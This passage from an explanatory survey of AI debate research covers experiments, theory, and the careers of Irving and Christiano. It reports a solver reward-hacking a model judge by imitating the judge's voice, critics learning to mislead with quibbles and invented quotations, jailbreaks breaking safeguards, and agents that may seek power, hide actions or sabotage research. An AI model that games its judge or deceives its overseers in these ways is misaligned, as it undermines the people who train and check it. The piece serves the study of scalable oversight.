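DeepMind ran the larger experiment. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent could stop reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

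1. The model solves a problem. Its private reasoning stays hidden from the other player and the judge.
2. The same model, now acting as the critic, writes a short attack on the solution.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. If six votes favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
5. The model trains on its results in both roles.

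| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by training on a judge instead of the answer key. That gain was only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened afterwards. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in the judge's voice, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because nobody would know when to stop training on a task with no answer key.

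The benefit depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the players.

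Both teams' critics became dishonest, partly because of the rules of their games. In the 2018 proposal, the two debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In both teams' games, the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution. By the end of training, the solver was right about three times in four, so the critic could usually win only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway, often by quibbling over the wording of the problem. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations.

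The same pressure made the solver more truthful. In another test, the researchers instructed it to give wrong answers. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because correct answers earned more reward. They call this a mild test because an instruction is much easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in training.

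DeepMind's experiment is closer to the 2018 proposal than any other work by its authors or their successors. It trains the debaters against each other, and the solver ends up doing much better than the judge, which can solve only 67% of the problems alone. However, the judge is a model rather than a person, and the critic's behaviour shows that honesty was not the winning strategy for both players. The problems are also mathematical, so their answers are unusually clear-cut. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say they care more about qualities that no automatic test can measure, such as whether code is easy to maintain.

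### Whether the critic has to train too

In a zero-sum game, each side should improve because the other does. The evidence for this is contradictory. In DeepMind's early trials, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic, but Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found that improving the critic made almost no difference.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training without changing any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a weaker model scored every combination. The researchers then calculated how often each solution would win if the solver picked n at random, with repeats allowed, and submitted the one the judge liked best. In a pool of N solutions, the one ranked r from the bottom wins with probability

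(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With ten random picks from 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single pick. Using the same method with the ranking reversed strengthens the critic. Adding 20 rebuttals to each criticism brought the total to about 52,500 model calls per question, at a cost of about $500.

The group tried this on 28 questions. On programming problems with no critic, stronger selection produced solutions that the judge preferred but that were worse, much as in DeepMind's training runs. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Selecting the critic's most damaging attacks brought no further measurable improvement on programming, puzzles or formal proofs.

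The two findings may be compatible. Irving's example of the Go program that learns bad habits from a fixed opponent suggests how. Over a long training run, a solver can learn which mistakes a fixed critic always misses, but picking the best of ten solutions gives it much less opportunity to do so. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that its selection was too weak, or its questions too easy, for a better critic to matter. If a fixed critic is enough, developers could get most of debate's benefit without training two opponents at once, the hardest part of debate.

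### Links to the original authors

Irving, Christiano, Amodei and Shlegeris did not co-write any of the papers reporting these experiments. The clearest connections are to Irving. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who has worked with Irving on the theory of debate, and Rohin Shah, a former DeepMind colleague of Irving's, contributed to both DeepMind papers. Jacob Pfau, who has co-written a paper on debate with Irving, belongs to the Arcadia team and supervised the training runs by Wells and colleagues.

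The earlier studies came mostly from a group around Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote both Parrish papers and those by Michael and Khan. He also led Anthropic's 2022 experiment with non-experts, with Amodei as a co-author. David Rein worked on two of the group's studies and later worked with Barnes on METR's time horizons. Elasky's team started from software that Arnesen had written. Carro's group, based largely in Buenos Aires, had read the 2018 authors' work but has no other obvious tie to them.

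### Whether the experiments could detect obfuscated arguments

In an online comment, Irving wrote that oversight experiments since the original paper, whether or not they used debate, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. An underpowered experiment is too small or insensitive to reveal an effect that exists. To detect obfuscated arguments, researchers would need questions that allow a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

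The newest experiments mostly fail this test. Carro's debaters had 300 words each in total, which is hardly enough to hide a mistake. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern doesn't directly apply to their format. Small question sets are also a problem. If a debater could build such an argument on one question in twenty, a set of 28 questions, like Arcadia's, would have a 24% chance of containing no such question. If it contained one, the effect on average accuracy would be less than four points, too little to distinguish from noise.

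DeepMind's solver had no word limit, so it could have hidden a flaw in a long derivation. The researchers did not count how often the critic missed such a flaw, but they used the answer key to train critics in a related side experiment. A critic trained to say whether a solution was right became accurate, while one trained to convince the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. Barnes had a similar problem when she knew that an argument about water pipes was wrong but couldn't show why. The similarity may be superficial, though. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent, and the critic may have been able to locate the error exactly.

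It is hard to find questions that are difficult for strong models and have answers researchers are sure of. For their follow-up, Elasky's team dropped three collections of questions because too many of the listed answers were wrong, and found that several others were too easy for the models. Irving has said he hopes to see new collections designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, and more experiments on people.

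He also thinks that Barnes set a higher standard than later studies did. Recent experiments count a significant improvement as success, while her target was more than 90% correct. Human judges in the newest studies fell well short of that, scoring 58% alone, 65% with weighted voting and 70% on COVID-19 claims. This is partly because the debates were short and the researchers chose judges partly for being wrong. But nobody has yet shown that people can reliably reach the truth by watching two models argue over material that the judges could, in principle, check.

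### Debates that end after a few turns

Irving also complained to 80,000 Hours that when models reason back and forth as opponents, they "can't get beyond a couple of turns" before their accuracy decays. People can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points, and he expects a superintelligent model to manage at least that. Experiments with today's models therefore can't show how debate will work when it is most needed.

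Several of the 2026 experiments measured what an extra turn added.

| Experiment | What came after the first criticism | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues, the three successful pairings | More speeches from both sides | None; 94–99% of verdicts stayed the same |
| Arcadia Alignment | A rebuttal | Better programs and puzzle answers, worse formal proofs |
| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | A rebuttal | No advantage |
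| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | A rebuttal | More accurate solutions and steadier judging |

These results support Irving's view that longer exchanges add little, but only the formal proofs show an extra turn doing harm. The better result with DeepMind's weakened judge is encouraging, because a person overseeing a superintelligent system would also be a weak judge. The rebuttals themselves are less encouraging, because the solver resorted to capital letters and accusations against the critic.

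Extra turns may also stop helping for reasons other than models losing track of the argument. Once a critic has pointed out the bug in a short program, there is nothing left to argue about. Arcadia's solvers were already close to the maximum score on two of the three tasks after one rebuttal. Its researchers had also turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often listed several false errors before a real one, and by then the judge was discounting their claims. Long debates might be worthwhile with harder questions and debaters that reason privately before responding.

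None of the 2026 experiments tried debates with many rounds. Carro's were the longest, with three turns a side, while the log-file example takes ten rounds. The 2018 argument relies on narrowing the disagreement repeatedly in this way. The experiments have mainly tested whether it helps a judge to hear one objection before deciding, and OpenAI's work on critics had already suggested that it does.

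## Christiano and Irving in government

In April 2024, Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Irving moved from DeepMind to the UK AI Safety Institute, where he was chief scientist until 2026. Both institutes are government bodies that test models companies have trained.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Name in 2024 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
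| Name since 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute |
| Parent body | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| The author's post | Christiano: head of AI safety, later senior technical adviser | Irving: chief scientist until 2026 |
| Work in public accounts | Testing models, reducing the risks they pose | The same, plus alignment research and grants |

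### The US institute

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, announced Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute on 16 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). President Biden had ordered the institute's creation, and the Commerce Department housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Christiano's job was to oversee tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, according to CDO Magazine's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI's Head of AI Safety* (2024).

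This work was similar to what ARC Evals, the team Christiano had started with Barnes, did with GPT-4, and neither drew much on debate or amplification.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. Barnes had preferred a nonprofit partly because a government team might not survive a change of administration. The institute did survive, though its new name omitted the word "safety", and Christiano worked there under both administrations. By September 2026 he was a senior technical adviser.

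The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, summarised his government work when he joined its board that month. The foundation said he had evaluated frontier models, including their national security implications, and worked on ways to reduce the risks. The summary doesn't name any particular test or mention alignment research like the UK institute's, though it is too short to rule such research out. UK AISI lists the Canadian and Australian governments' institutes as backers of its alignment grants, but not the US institute. The list is easy to misread because the Canadian institute is also abbreviated as CAISI.

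### Why Irving joined the UK institute

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two reasons for joining. He worried that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every technical approach still had to reach some conceptual or experimental milestone before anyone could confidently rely on it, and researchers had known about many of the open problems for years. Obfuscated arguments, which had stalled work on debate in 2020, were one such problem. Irving was hopeful about many of the approaches if researchers had enough time, and he thought governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices.

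He also expected to have more influence there. All of AI safety was short of people, but technical work close to policy was especially short of senior researchers. He asked many people for advice, and all but one favored the institute. Working at companies had made him uneasy, because safety research there also speeds up AI progress. He thought the benefits outweighed this in many cases, but found the argument hard to live with day to day.

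Before accepting, he asked what he would do at an institute that already had people running evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on the whiteboard. He ended up spending most of his time on safety cases for loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument can be that a weak model isn't able to do serious harm, but for a strong model it has to include reasons why the model won't do harm that it could do. Debate and amplification were attempts to supply some of those reasons.

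### What the UK institute tested

Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that by early 2026 the institute had about 250 people, close to 100 of them technical staff. Its tests focused on biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control. The teams for cyberattacks and loss of control merged, because a model that escaped its developers' control would probably need hacking skills. Other staff studied how well models persuade people and how people become emotionally dependent on them.

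The institute tested models in several ways, some much slower than others:

1. A program gives the model long tasks, such as a simulated cyberattack, and records what it does. This can take days even when nobody has to intervene.
2. People question the model to find out how much it knows about a subject and how useful it would be to someone who asked for help.
3. People do experiments in a biology laboratory with the model's advice.

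Laboratory experiments take too long to finish before a company releases a model, so the institute ran them separately and used the results to check what the faster tests were measuring. Staff also used software to help them read records of the model's attempts and see whether it had failed because the task was too hard or because of a minor problem that would soon disappear.

More capable models take longer to evaluate because their answers keep improving the longer they think, so an evaluator who stops a strong model early will underestimate it. Irving compared this to Go, where he runs out of ideas about a position after a couple of minutes, while a professional can study it for hours and keep finding better moves.

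The companies took part voluntarily and often allowed little time before a release, so the institute was moving towards longer projects with developers. In one of these, with Anthropic and OpenAI, it found a series of jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards, early enough for the companies to improve the filters meant to stop them.

Irving said the institute had tested about 30 models or versions of models and had broken through the safeguards whenever it tried, though it did not try every time. Breaking through had become harder where developers had made a serious effort, mainly in biology. He thought even imperfect safeguards were worth having, because they delay some people and deter others.

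The institute's testing drew little on the 2018 proposals, but its alignment team drew on them heavily. The team concentrated on honesty, which was also the aim of debate. Honesty here meant that a model should tell people what it knows and how sure it is. Irving accepted that honesty is only one part of alignment, but he thought it was the most important part for his team to work on and a suitable one for a government.

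Between June 2024 and August 2025, Irving published 14 posts on the discussion site LessWrong, alone or with colleagues. Five have "debate" or "scalable oversight" in the title, including one on a new debate protocol and one that sketches a safety case based on debate. Several others are about AI control, the effort to prevent harm from a model that might be untrustworthy.

### The Alignment Project

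In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research elsewhere. Irving said that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", in a statement quoted in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund was large for the field. The news site estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such research, had given around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

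The number of countries with grants comes from the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the size of the grants comes from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The other figures below come from UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the first grants in February 2026.

| The Alignment Project's first round | |
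|---|---|
| Money at launch | over £15 million |
| Money by February 2026 | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI |
| Applications | over 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlisted | 101 |
| Grants | 60, in 8 countries |
| Size of a grant | £50,000 to £1 million |

Fewer than one in 13 applications succeeded, although about three in five of those shortlisted did. If the whole £27 million went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. The institute raised some of the money from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI supplied about a fifth, and Anthropic and Microsoft were also backers.

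The February announcement doesn't divide the grants by field, so it doesn't show what share went to scalable oversight. Many of the alignment questions the institute suggested to applicants were about scalable oversight and debate. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that this reflected the past work of the institute's staff and their collaborators, not a belief that those areas were more important. Applicants could also propose something else. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project had to help either prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they might attempt, or design systems that don't attempt them.

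One of the three projects in the announcement, LawZero's, has an obvious connection to debate. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. The training is also meant to keep the checker from pursuing goals of its own. In the second project, economists at Yale and MIT apply the theory of rules and incentives to AI, including what happens if a system deliberately forgets things. The third, at Stanford, is about making the results of training easier to predict.

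Irving wanted to bring in people from fields that had hardly studied alignment, such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. He hoped they could show, under plausible assumptions, which kinds of training are more likely to work, or find an obstacle that no current method gets around. He did not expect them to prove that an AI system is safe. One theorist funded by the institute had found that the best way to get proofs in complexity theory from language models was to have one model write a proof and a different model check it, because a model is less strict when checking its own work.

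Recruiting theorists was difficult because the problems are poorly defined. Irving gave the example of the Alignment Research Center, which publishes mathematical conjectures for others to settle but warns that it may have stated them wrongly, and that only a corrected version might matter for safety. A mathematician could therefore spend months on a proof that turns out to be irrelevant to safety.

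The list of research areas in cognitive science appeared in August 2025 under Irving's name alone. Six years earlier, he and Askell had called for social scientists to work on AI safety, and the fund could now pay some of them. Its advisers included Buck Shlegeris, another of the 2018 authors, and Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs, the branch of complexity theory that the main idea of debate comes from.

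The government had said a second round would follow, and the institute expected to open it in summer 2026. The institute later announced that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it still planned other academic grants.

### Irving's case for leaving the companies

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments. His main argument was that the companies already employ a lot of these researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government or a nonprofit. He meant the next few people to move, and agreed that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once.

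Irving thinks a researcher who feels she has to stay because nobody else is pursuing her idea takes too narrow a view of what she can do. In his view, she probably knows enough to advise a government on many subjects, and her company would to some extent pick up the work she left. His own experience doesn't support that last point very well. He told The Cognitive Revolution that human debate experiments had almost stopped for years after Barnes's work at OpenAI, that he had failed to get them going at DeepMind, and that he regretted the lost time.

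Governments can also do things that companies and nonprofits can't. Researchers inside one can work with its security services, which know more about some of the threats, and they are close to the officials who make policy. Some governments listen mainly to other governments. Irving recalled presenting the institute's findings abroad together with research by METR and Apollo Research, another group that evaluates models. He thought those groups would have received less attention on their own.

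Another of his reasons was that the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and companies racing each other won't want to use them. A pause of a few months might give companies time to use a method that is two to ten times slower. At the Alignment Research Center, Christiano had assumed the competition would continue and looked for a method that costs about as much as ordinary training. If no such method exists, government pressure may be the only way to get companies to use a safe one.

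However, some research is hard to move into government. A government team would struggle to repeat DeepMind's 2026 experiment on training debaters, which used a company's own model and a lot of computing. The argument for working in government is stronger for people who evaluate models or study theory. The UK institute also found it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than experienced ones, so a senior person would probably make more difference there.

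Irving believes that not every country needs the same kind of institute. He advised smaller countries to do enough research to build their own expertise, but not to evaluate every risk themselves. They could then combine their evidence with that of other governments and nonprofits before taking it to policymakers.

Politics was less of a problem for Irving than Barnes might have expected. The government that founded the institute supported it, and so did the next one. He found the institute less bureaucratic than DeepMind at first, though it became more bureaucratic as it grew. But the job limited what he could say in public. As a civil servant, he declined to give The Cognitive Revolution a probability of catastrophe. After he left, 80,000 Hours asked him when AI development should slow down, and he said "Now." He had left because it was better for his partner to be back in the US.

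### Christiano on the board of the OpenAI Foundation

On 9 September 2026, Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would be a director of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's notice, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

The committee oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI and has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, according to *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026). The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also advises the UK's Alignment Project. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in September 2024, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*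 (Morris, 2024).

Christiano kept his advisory post at CAISI, which created a conflict of interest. He agreed to recuse himself there from all matters concerning OpenAI and from evaluations of any developer's models. These recusals leave him free to act on the OpenAI committee, but he can no longer do the work the US institute hired him for in 2024.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was "currently on track to reduce" the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "to an acceptable level". He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and said these numbers were subjective and did not come from a precise model. His estimates imply that the yearly risk will grow. If the first year passes safely, the chance of a catastrophe in the following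 two is about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year.

Christiano's first concern was that AI systems may soon be able to do all AI research themselves. OpenAI had predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, while he thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better systems would then produce still better ones. He wrote that within six months this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in the nearly ten years since the introduction of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He called the evidence for such a feedback loop very uncertain.

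Christiano also worried about the way companies train AI agents. Rewarding agents for getting as high a score as possible could teach them to seek power and hide what they have done, and he thought recent incidents had shown that this risk was not just theoretical. If companies built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently and thought most people could die.

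He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it acted as the situation required. Developers could improve their precautions, slow down where necessary, publish evidence about the dangers and agree on common standards without waiting for governments. But he thought that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would also require coordination within and between countries. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices.

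Oversight of this kind is different from scalable oversight, in which people's judgements train a model. When OpenAI's labellers compared summaries of novels, their choices changed how the next version of the model wrote, whereas the Safety and Security Committee's decisions change what the company does. If a model has learned to hide bugs in its code, a good critic could keep training from rewarding that behaviour. The committee could refuse to release the model, but the model would go on hiding bugs until somebody retrained it. The committee can, however, deal with problems that debate and amplification can't, such as a thief stealing a well-trained model or the company giving the model too much access to its own systems.

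The committee faces one of the same difficulties as a debate judge, because OpenAI's staff know much more about the models than its members do. It also has no equivalent of the opposing debater, who is rewarded for exposing false claims. Christiano's technical knowledge should help it ask better questions. People outside OpenAI have less information, and he advised them to judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

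## Repairing the theory of debate, from DeepMind to Resolution

Irving kept working on the problem of obfuscated arguments as he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the UK AI Security Institute. While other researchers tried debate on language models, he returned to the mathematics with two DeepMind colleagues, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. They looked for rules under which an honest debater with realistic computing power can win. They published one set in 2023 and another, which addresses obfuscated arguments more directly, in 2025.

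### Writing out the whole argument

The 2018 theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, which rules out obfuscated arguments. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues allowed the honest debater only a little more work than solving the problem takes, and put no limit on the dishonest debater's computation. They called the result doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

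Their motivating example is a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage has to be right, but having experts read whole contracts just to train a model would be far too expensive. The simplest version of the new rules works like this:

1. Alice gives an answer and writes out every step of the reasoning behind it. Each step is either mechanical or a small question that a person could judge.
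2. Bob goes through the steps and either accepts them all or names one that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only the step that Bob named.

Bob can find a false step here because the theory assumes he can predict what a person would say about each step. For a 10,000-step argument, he makes about 10,000 checks, which is roughly as much work as Alice did to write it, and the judge makes one check.

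Irving gave 80,000 Hours a political example of why such an opponent is useful. Robert Moses, an official in New York, drafted state laws with clauses that gave him extra power, and legislators noticed the clauses only after voting. The trick would have failed if someone equally skilled had read the drafts for the other side.

People often disagree about small questions, so the full version of the rules uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to collect the studies, discard any with clearly flawed methods and combine the rest. Alice wants to discard one study and says that 75% of people would agree it is clearly flawed. A random draw with those odds decides whether it is discarded, and each debater supplies part of the randomness so that neither can rig the draw. If Bob disputes the 75%, the judge puts the question to human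 raters. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins if it is, say, 40%.

The full version also requires that small changes in how people answer have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If the chance of a "yes" shifts by at most one percentage point on every small question, the chance of reaching the final conclusion can shift by at most K points. The number of human judgements needed to settle a dispute grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument. For an argument of 10,000 steps, the method therefore saves work only if K is well below 100.

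The number of human judgements is fixed, but it can still be large. When K is 1, the published rules require nearly 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. Proofs of this kind seldom aim for practical constants, and the team also checked a version with different constants using Lean, a program for verifying proofs. The result shows how the work required grows, but it doesn't provide a practical procedure for running debates.

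Doubly-efficient debate loses much of what made the 2018 proposal attractive. In the log-file example, Alice only had to split the parts that Bob disputed. Under the new rules, she has to write out answers to all 2,047 questions in the tree. For a large change to a computer program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The method also doesn't help with problems whose solutions no person could check, even with a great deal of time. Barnes and Christiano had described much the same limit in 2020, and the work on doubly-efficient debate made it a theorem.

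### Human judgement as a black box

Complexity theorists already knew how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover. According to one well-known result, the prover can encode a solution so that the verifier gets useful evidence of whether it is right by reading just three randomly chosen bits. If a company could do this with contracts, it wouldn't need an opponent to check them.

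Such methods work only if the problem has a precise mathematical definition, and nobody has one for human judgement. A developer can ask a person whether a clause is ambiguous and get an answer, but can't write down the procedure that produced it. Complexity theorists call a source of answers like this an oracle. A result "relativises" if it stays true whichever oracle everyone involved can consult. The well-known results about single provers don't relativise, because they are false for some oracles.

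A theorem about debate therefore has to relativise to apply to human judges, which rules out some of the most powerful tools in the field. Irving wrote about this restriction in a June 2025 post, "The need to relativise in debate". The 2023 rules satisfy it because the debaters and the judge only ask for human judgements and never need to know how people reach them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argued that competition between two debaters could make up for the lost tools. *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026) presents doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for computations that consult an oracle, so a second debater may not always be necessary. If these protocols work for realistic tasks, developers could check some long pieces of reasoning without training an opponent. Debate would then need a justification other than efficiency for those tasks.

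### An opponent who may be unsure

In the original game, Bob loses if he can't find the false step in Alice's argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues gave him an easier job. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

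1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question.
2. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into a few parts whose answers would settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the parts.
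5. The software draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the question. If Alice said his earlier figure was too low, she gains when the result is higher and loses when it is lower. If she said it was too high, the signs are reversed.
6. Alice picks one part, and steps 3 to 5 repeat with that part as the question.
7. At the lowest level, a person judges the part. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict and Bob's figure, depending on whether she named the right direction.

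Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Rewards get larger towards the bottom, so the comparison with a human verdict counts most.

To see how the rewards work, suppose the question is whether most of three trials found that a drug works, and all three did. Alice truthfully says yes. There is only one split, and a person then judges one trial. The first reward is worth up to a quarter of a point, the check in step 5 up to half a point, and the human verdict up to one point.

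| What Bob does | First estimate | Check in step 5 | Human verdict | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 100% for the claim and for every trial | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives 20% for the claim, then 100% for every trial | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Gives 20% for the claim and about 47% for each trial | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Bob loses least by telling the truth. In the second row, he contradicts himself and Alice collects the difference. In the third, he stays consistent by claiming an 80% chance that two of the trials failed, without saying which two. That commits him to a low probability that any given trial succeeded, so he loses when the person reads one and finds that it did.

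Now suppose Alice lies by claiming that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges and claims that none of them contains it. One of these four claims is false, but nobody knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to pick the false one. If Alice kept splitting the ranges in the same way, his chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row would be about one in a million.

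Under the new rules, Bob says that the number is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the four claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the check. If she picks a range and says his 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 otherwise, for an average of zero. Saying it is too high doesn't help either. She would have done better giving a true answer she could defend than lying.

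Like a bookmaker, Bob only has to set odds that Alice can't beat on average, and he can do this without knowing who will win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such odds exist for any strategy Alice uses, even if she deliberately obfuscates her argument. The same idea applies to code review, where a reviewer can rarely point straight to a bug but can often say which parts of a program look risky. To get Bob to raise his estimates, Alice has to provide convincing tests.

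### What the guarantee requires

Honest answers win only if the argument for them is stable. Suppose each part of an argument has at most a small chance ε of being misjudged. The argument is stable with constant ρ if the chance of misjudging the whole argument is at most ρ times ε. In the game, the reward at each level is ρ times the reward at the level above. The example with three trials used ρ = 2.

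Claims that rest on a lot of separate evidence do well by this measure. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies. If he chose them at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being discredited, and the conclusion would change every time, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a proof with 100 necessary steps fails if any one is wrong. If a critic picks one step at random to be wrong, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is overturned every time, so ρ is 100.

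Bob can defeat an unstable argument by doubting every part a little, even if the argument is correct. The rules are then safe but not useful, because they reject a true answer along with the false ones that resemble it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since the judge can't tell the true answer from the false ones. They suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs and keeping debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They don't know how many important questions would fit neatly into one of these two groups.

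The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how its authors had defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the corrected version, dated 23 July 2026. The authors thank Barnes for her probing questions about the stability requirement.

The honest prover must also be able to defend every part of her argument. Experts often can't, as the physics debates showed. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people frequently guess an answer from experience and make up the reasoning afterwards, and that models do the same. He said that on a hike he might duck under a branch by reflex, then remember seeing it and deciding to duck. A model that reaches true conclusions this way may not be able to break them into smaller claims it can defend, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will win.

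Bob needs the same rules of thumb as Alice. The proof builds his strategy from many calls to hers, so he can use anything she knows. This is natural if one model plays both roles, but an estimator made from a different or weaker model might miss patterns that Alice can exploit. Bob's effort is "comparable" to Alice's only in a theoretical sense, because one factor in the bound is 64 when she splits each claim in two, 4,096 when she splits it in four and about a billion when she splits it in ten.

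The proof also does not show how to obtain such an estimator. It describes a procedure that would improve Bob's probabilities step by step, but each step requires knowing the true answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good strategy. Because the theorem assumes that Bob responds to whatever Alice does, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training him several times for every update to her. They also recommend asking debaters for explicit probabilities. DeepMind's 2026 experiment, which Brown-Cohen also worked on, used a simpler game in which the critic wrote a short attack on the whole solution.

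The new rules do provide a useful training signal sooner. In a debate with ten levels of four-way splits, a Bob who challenged parts at random might take a million debates to catch one flaw. If the argument is stable with a ρ of 2, training should get a useful signal after closer to a thousand debates.

### Errors that all the judges share

These theorems treat human judgement as the truth. Occasional random mistakes by judges do little harm in training. If each judge errs this way 10% of the time, the right answer still wins most debates, so the model learns to give it. But if all the judges make the same mistake on 10% of questions, the model learns the wrong answers to those questions, and asking more people doesn't help.

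Debate could make this problem worse, because it often settles a large question by asking people a very small one. If 1% of the 1,024 smallest questions in a tree reliably fool people, a dishonest debater could try to steer the debate toward any of about ten questions. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses which part to pursue. At the bottom of the tree, Bob loses if he reports the truth and the judge believes something else.

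The 2023 paper left open whether debate can tolerate an oracle that is wrong on some questions. Irving returned to the problem in a May 2025 post, "Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight". One idea from his group at the UK institute is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. This rule would need a safeguard to stop a dishonest debater from blocking questions that would expose its dishonesty.

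Ambiguous language is a related weakness. Barnes's team had countered it with cross-examination, but the prover-estimator rules don't include that. Alice could therefore use a word in different senses in different parts of her argument, and a person who judges only one part would see nothing wrong.

### A safety case with blank boxes

A month before the prover-estimator paper appeared, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, including Irving, set out what else a developer would have to show in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). They imagined a company with a model slightly better than people at AI research that wants to argue that the model won't sabotage its work, for instance by faking data.

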